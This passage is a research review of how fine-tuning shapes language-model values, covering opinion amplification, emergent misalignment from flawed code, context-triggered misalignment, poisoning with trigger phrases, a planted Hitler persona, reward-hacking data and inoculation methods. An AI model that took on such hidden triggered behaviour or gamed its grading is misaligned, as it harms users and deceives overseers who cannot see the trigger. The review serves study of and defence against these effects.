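In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) controlled the number of examples exactly. They took questions from American opinion surveys on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. The set had 200 questions for political party, 156 for education and 104 for religion. They trained models on 25 paraphrases of each question in one part of the set and tested them on the rest.

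They made eleven versions of the training data, in which one group's answers made up 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100 per cent of the examples. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters trained on each version by five paths: supervised fine-tuning alone, or fine-tuning followed by DPO, by GRPO, or by both in either order. In the main comparison, only the last stage of each path used the uneven mixture, and any earlier stages used balanced data. The result is an agreement score:

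agreement = answers matching group 1 / (answers matching group 1 + answers matching group 2)

If 70 per cent of the examples gave one group's answers and the model then agreed with that group on 90 per cent of the questions, training would have amplified the imbalance by 20 percentage points.

On questions covered in training, all three models amplified the majority opinion, whichever path they followed and whichever pair of groups the data compared. The scoring could explain part of this. If researchers record only the most probable answer, a model that gives the majority answer a probability of 70 per cent on every question will be scored as agreeing with the majority every time. But the amplification remained when Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities. It nearly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

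In the experiment, the minority opinion fell below its share of the data, which counts against the simple account in which rare experiences take over. If 30 per cent of the examples express an opinion, ordinary training should lead the model to express it 30 per cent of the time. Weighting each example in proportion to its surprise would raise this to about 40 per cent, by the same calculation as for the gamble.

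Both opinions answered the same questions, so they competed for the same parameters. Theory predicts that Adam will favour the common experience in that situation. The result therefore does not rule out that a rare experience would do better if it had a subject of its own.

The models also moved towards the majority opinion on questions the training had not covered, though by a smaller amount. They had therefore learned something broader than the answers to particular questions. Most of the change came as a group's share of the data rose from 30 to 70 per cent, and increasing the share further added little.

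The training path affected amplification more than the model or topic did. Amplification was weakest on the two paths that ended with GRPO. The researchers suggest that GRPO learns little from a group of identical answers, so its effect weakens as the model becomes more certain. DPO compares a fixed pair of answers, so it doesn't depend on variety in what the model writes.

### How far later training removes a preference

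Liu and colleagues also tested whether these preferences last. They began with eleven Llama models whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0 to 99 per cent, then trained each one on further mixtures. A second round of supervised fine-tuning removed the original preference in every case. The models reached equal agreement with the two parties when each party's answers made up between 40 and 60 per cent of the new data.

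DPO preserved much more of the models' earlier preferences. Training on balanced data changed those preferences little, and a model with an extreme preference needed a clear majority of opposing examples to reach equal agreement. When training included GRPO, some models never reached equal agreement with any mixture of examples. How long a value lasts therefore depends on the method of later training as well as the data used.

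Models that ended up with the same preference also held it more or less firmly depending on their training history. The researchers scaled down the parameter changes from the last stage of training and counted how often answers switched to the other party's position. Among models that had trained in two stages and ended up favouring Democrats, 59 per cent of answers switched if the model had first favoured Republicans, compared with 1 per cent if it had favoured Democrats from the start. Some of this difference is expected, because shrinking the last stage's changes moves the model back towards its state after the previous stage. But further fine-tuning on opposing answers produced a similar difference in models trained in three stages, where 83 per cent of answers switched with one training history and 28 per cent with the other.

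Preferences even passed between models through data that did not mention them. The researchers used the trained models as teachers, which answered 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary test sets, including one of school mathematics problems. They then fine-tuned smaller student models on these answers (distillation). In every combination they tried, students moved towards their teacher's political, educational or religious leaning. Even the mathematics answers, which do not look like examples that shape values, had this effect. An example's subject and apparent importance therefore do not show what it will teach, which is a further reason to measure influence by retraining.

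### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported the best-known case of narrow training with broad effects. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws, without being asked to and without any warning. The model then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code. It praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 20 per cent of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned in ordinary conversation, and 65 per cent when the prompt resembled a coding task.

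Every example in the fine-tuning data taught the same lesson, so no rare group of examples dominated what the model learned. The data were a tiny fraction of everything the model had trained on, but they made up the entire last stage. The model applied the lesson surprisingly widely.

One of the original control experiments supports this reading. The assistant wrote the same flawed code, but the user had requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Models trained on these examples showed no broad misalignment in the original tests. With a legitimate request, the flawed code no longer implies bad intentions, so the result fits the proposal that post-training selects which character a model plays. But the request also makes the flawed code easier to predict, so surprise could be part of the explanation.

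### Failures that appear only in related contexts

Because developers would rarely fine-tune a model on harmful data alone, Dubiński and colleagues mixed harmful examples with harmless ones. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But 4.3 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the researchers changed a question about making money quickly to ask about the maritime industry, and 8.7 per cent were misaligned when it replied to a remark about being bored on a fishing trip.

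The researchers found the same pattern when they mixed flawed code with ordinary helpful conversations. Under standard tests, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4 per cent even when flawed code made up 90 per cent of the data. When the researchers told the model to write its answers in a code template, the rate rose to 22.3 per cent for a model trained on 20 per cent flawed code and 25.0 per cent for one trained on 90 per cent. The second model's data contained four and a half times the share of flawed code, but its rate was only about a tenth higher.

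The flawed examples seem to have had influence far out of proportion to their number because the harmless conversations contained little or no code. The flawed examples were therefore nearly all the code the model saw in fine-tuning, whatever their share of the fine-tuning data. They dominated its behaviour on code and had almost no effect elsewhere. In the same way, a rare token can strongly affect parameters that other tokens seldom use.

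Ordinary training afterwards removed most of the misalignment but left a weak trace of the earlier training. After GPT-4o had trained on flawed code alone and then on 10,000 harmless conversations, 0.41 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the code template was used and about 0.1 per cent without it. The remaining misaligned answers came from two of the eight questions.

Misaligned behaviour can be confined to a context even when the training data contains no harmless examples for contrast. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026) fine-tuned three models on harmful medical advice only, and every request asked for the answer in a particular format. When test questions included that format request, between 12.2 and 22.8 per cent of answers were misaligned, compared with between 0 and 1 per cent when they did not. Rewording the request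 roughly halved the rate in the model tested but did not remove the effect. The separation was weaker for financial advice, with up to 16.25 per cent of answers misaligned without the format request. Saxena suggests that this is because ideas about money and risk overlap more with the rest of what the model has learned.

Other researchers have found that roughly the same small number of planted documents can affect models of very different sizes, often by teaching them to give an unwanted response to a rare trigger phrase.

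Narrow training also leaves detectable traces inside a model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 fine-tuned models with their versions before fine-tuning. It measured how the two versions' activations, the numbers a network computes internally, differed on the first five tokens of ordinary web text. Amplifying this difference and adding it to a fine-tuned model's activations as it wrote made the model produce text like its fine-tuning data. A model trained on risky financial advice began to recommend high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista. An automated investigator with access to the differences was over 30 times better at identifying details of the training than one that could only chat with the models.

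The researchers suspect that the model overfits to whatever all the fine-tuning examples have in common. A component that every gradient shares would add up over the run, like the ten aligned gradients that outweighed 990 random ones. Mixing pretraining text into the data removed most of the trace, though it sometimes made the model learn the intended lesson less well. The researchers warn that narrowly fine-tuned models may therefore be a poor guide to ordinary post-training, which uses much more varied data. This warning applies to most of the experiments on emergent misalignment.

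### Doubts about the measurements

Some critics question how much of emergent misalignment comes from harmful content. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on harmless but odd data. The share of its coherent answers that counted as misaligned was 5.88 per cent after training on unpopular tastes in art and music, and 4.52 per cent after training on crude answers about bodily functions. Rates of a few per cent after harmful training may therefore reflect a general loss of earlier safety training. The rates for the fish recipes are similar, but in that experiment the same model gave no misaligned answers to the matching questions without a maritime theme, which a general loss would not explain.

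In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found something similar with people's answers to chemistry questions on a public website. Fine-tuning on the most downvoted answers produced broad misalignment, and fine-tuning on the most upvoted ones did too, to a smaller degree.

The scoring adds further uncertainty. In most of these studies, another language model acts as a judge and rates each answer from 0 to 100, and the researchers count an answer as misaligned if its rating falls below a threshold. Gupta and colleagues rescored identical answers with different judges and slightly different rules, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent. A difference of a few percentage points between studies that used different judges may therefore be due to the scoring alone.

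A more careful benchmark still finds the effect. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 data sets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. They left out test questions on the same subject as the training data, and measured each change as a share of the room left for the behaviour to get worse:

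shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A rise from 20 to 60 per cent would give a shift of 0.5. The average shift ranged from 0.001 for one Qwen model to 0.565 for a Ministral model. Control models trained on the same questions with good answers hardly changed, so the bad answers caused the shifts. However, these controls don't address the finding of Gupta and colleagues, because the good answers were normal, not odd.

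All eight models were trained with the same data, learning rate and number of passes, yet some changed greatly and others barely at all. The starting model seems to affect the outcome at least as much as the training data does. Part of the variation may have technical causes, since the Ministral model also lost some general ability, and the fine-tuning method may have updated too few of the Qwen model's parameters.

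### Making a trait less surprising

Inoculation prompting comes closest to a test of surprise-driven learning. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally, the model would learn both habits. The researchers added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and left it out during testing. The model then answered in English, often in capitals. When half the answers were in Spanish and half in French, adding the instruction to the Spanish half made the model reliably answer in French.

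The method also worked on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow behaviour makes a model's broader conduct worse. The researchers trained models on flawed code, on exploiting weaknesses in how tasks are graded, and on unpopular tastes such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. All three data sets caused some emergent misalignment. Adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced it in every case, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour.

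Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. For example, if a model gives a Spanish reply a probability of 1 per cent without the instruction and 95 per cent with it, the pressure towards the first Spanish token in a single update falls from 0.99 to 0.05, or to about a twentieth. The example keeps the same nominal weight in the data, but the model learns much less from it about speaking Spanish.

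Two further tests support this explanation. In the first, an instruction worked only if it described the unwanted trait, and a similar one that did not mention flaws in the code had no effect. In the second, the researchers taught a model that Alice writes in capitals and Bob speaks Spanish. Instructions that relied on these invented associations worked only after the model had learned them. The wording was the same before and after, so the difference came from what the model had learned to expect.

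The results on unpopular tastes suggest the same thing. Training on popular tastes, in the same question-and-answer form, caused no emergent misalignment. Unpopular tastes might have had broader effects because they are more surprising or because they imply an unusual character, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

The closest parallel in animal learning is blocking, in which an animal that has learned that a light predicts food learns little about a second cue later presented with the light. The instruction corresponds to the light, because it already predicts the Spanish reply and leaves little for the rest of the model to learn. If the parallel holds, the instruction should still be able to produce the trait after training, just as the light still makes the animal expect food.

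A trait suppressed by inoculation can return when the test prompt resembles the training instruction. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on 90 answers that matched details of Hitler's life, each in a distinctive format, among 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the model said it was Hitler in 31 per cent of tests that asked for this format. After training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", seven of ten models did so at most 1 per cent of the time. When the test included the same instruction, the rate was close to 100 per cent. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters often brought the persona back. The models had learned the trait but tied it to the instruction, so inoculation may work by linking the trait to a different cue as well as by making the training data less surprising.

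Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, replaced the instruction with a change to the model itself. They first trained an adapter, a small set of additional parameters, to produce only the unwanted trait. They attached it to the model and froze it, trained a second adapter on data with both wanted and unwanted traits, and then discarded the first. The loss at the start of the second stage was lower with the frozen adapter attached, as expected if the adapter made the data less surprising.

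This method suppressed unwanted traits in nine experiments, and the simplest version left far fewer hidden triggers than inoculation prompting did. Supplying a trait during training therefore seems to be able to reduce how much the model learns it, even without a verbal cue. In one experiment, the model trained on French text in a cipher that it could not write on request. An instruction to use the cipher did not stop the model from learning it, presumably because the instruction did not make the text easier to predict. With the adapter, the model learned French without reliably learning the cipher. But methods that suppressed the unwanted trait more strongly often weakened the wanted one too, and the margins of error were wide.

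There is also some evidence that more surprising training text leads to more misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for wrong answers. When GPT-4.1 had written the training answers itself, 11.6 per cent of its later answers to unrelated questions were misaligned under the same instruction. When another model had written them, which made them less predictable to GPT-4.1, the figure was 21.6 per cent. In two other models, misalignment rose with the average surprise of the training text across five levels. Text from another model also differs in style and content, so surprise may not be the only cause.

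### A direct test

All these studies of surprise changed the prompt, the model or the source of the text. A direct test would train copies of one model on the same examples, change only the weights or the optimizer, and then measure values. The nearest experiment is by Zhang and colleagues, who fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice under several learning-rate schedules, some of which raised and lowered the rate repeatedly. They looked for pairs of runs in which one model had learned the advice at least as well as the other but behaved better on other subjects. The differences were small, and shrank as they tested more answers.

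This suggests that the schedule hardly matters once a model has learned the data equally well. But all the examples taught the same values, so giving some of them more weight could not favour one value over another. A stronger test needs examples that teach conflicting values.

The survey questions that Liu and colleagues used would suit this purpose. Suppose 90 per cent of the training examples give one group's answer and 10 per cent give the other's, and nothing in a question shows which answer will follow. The table gives the probability at which the minority answer should settle under each version of training.

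| Version of training | Probability of the minority answer |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 10% |
| Minority examples have a weight of 9 | 50% |
| Nine copies of each minority example, equal weights | 50% |
| Weight proportional to the example's surprise | 25% |
| The same surprise weights, shuffled among the examples | 10% |

The copies would show whether weight and number have the same effect in a large model. The shuffled weights would separate the effect of favouring surprising examples from the effect of making the updates more uneven. The weights in each batch should average 1 in every version, so that no version has a higher overall learning rate. Since the actual models amplified the majority, the versions should be compared with one another rather than with the percentages in the table.

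The researchers would then repeat the equal-weight version with SGD, AdamW and Muon, using small and large batches and tuning each optimizer separately. They should compare the models at the same unweighted training loss. In half of the runs, the minority examples could have their own subject or format, since theory and the experiments on flawed code both suggest that this helps a minority. They could later apply DPO and GRPO with and without the terms that weight their examples.

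The test of values would use questions that the training did not cover, practical choices and open conversation. Half the prompts should contain cues from the training data, because misalignment can disappear from standard tests but remain in contexts related to that data. Researchers would also need at least two judges, fixed scoring rules and a check that the model had not simply become less capable. With 100 questions and agreement near 50 per cent, chance alone gives a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so detecting small effects would take several hundred questions and several training runs per version.

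Influence estimates are not reliable enough to establish dominance on their own, so the researchers would also retrain the models without the minority examples and, for comparison, without a random tenth of the data. Finally, they would give every model the same further training and repeat the tests.

Testing five versions of the weights and two more optimizers, each with two batch sizes and five random starts, would take 70 runs for one model and one pair of groups. This is feasible, given that the main comparison by Liu and colleagues covered 495 combinations of eleven mixtures, five paths, three models and three pairs of groups. If weighting by surprise changed the model's answers to questions covered in training but not to new ones, it would have affected what the model remembered and not its values. If answers to new questions also changed, and stayed changed after further training,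 that would be direct evidence that unequal learning can shape a model's values.
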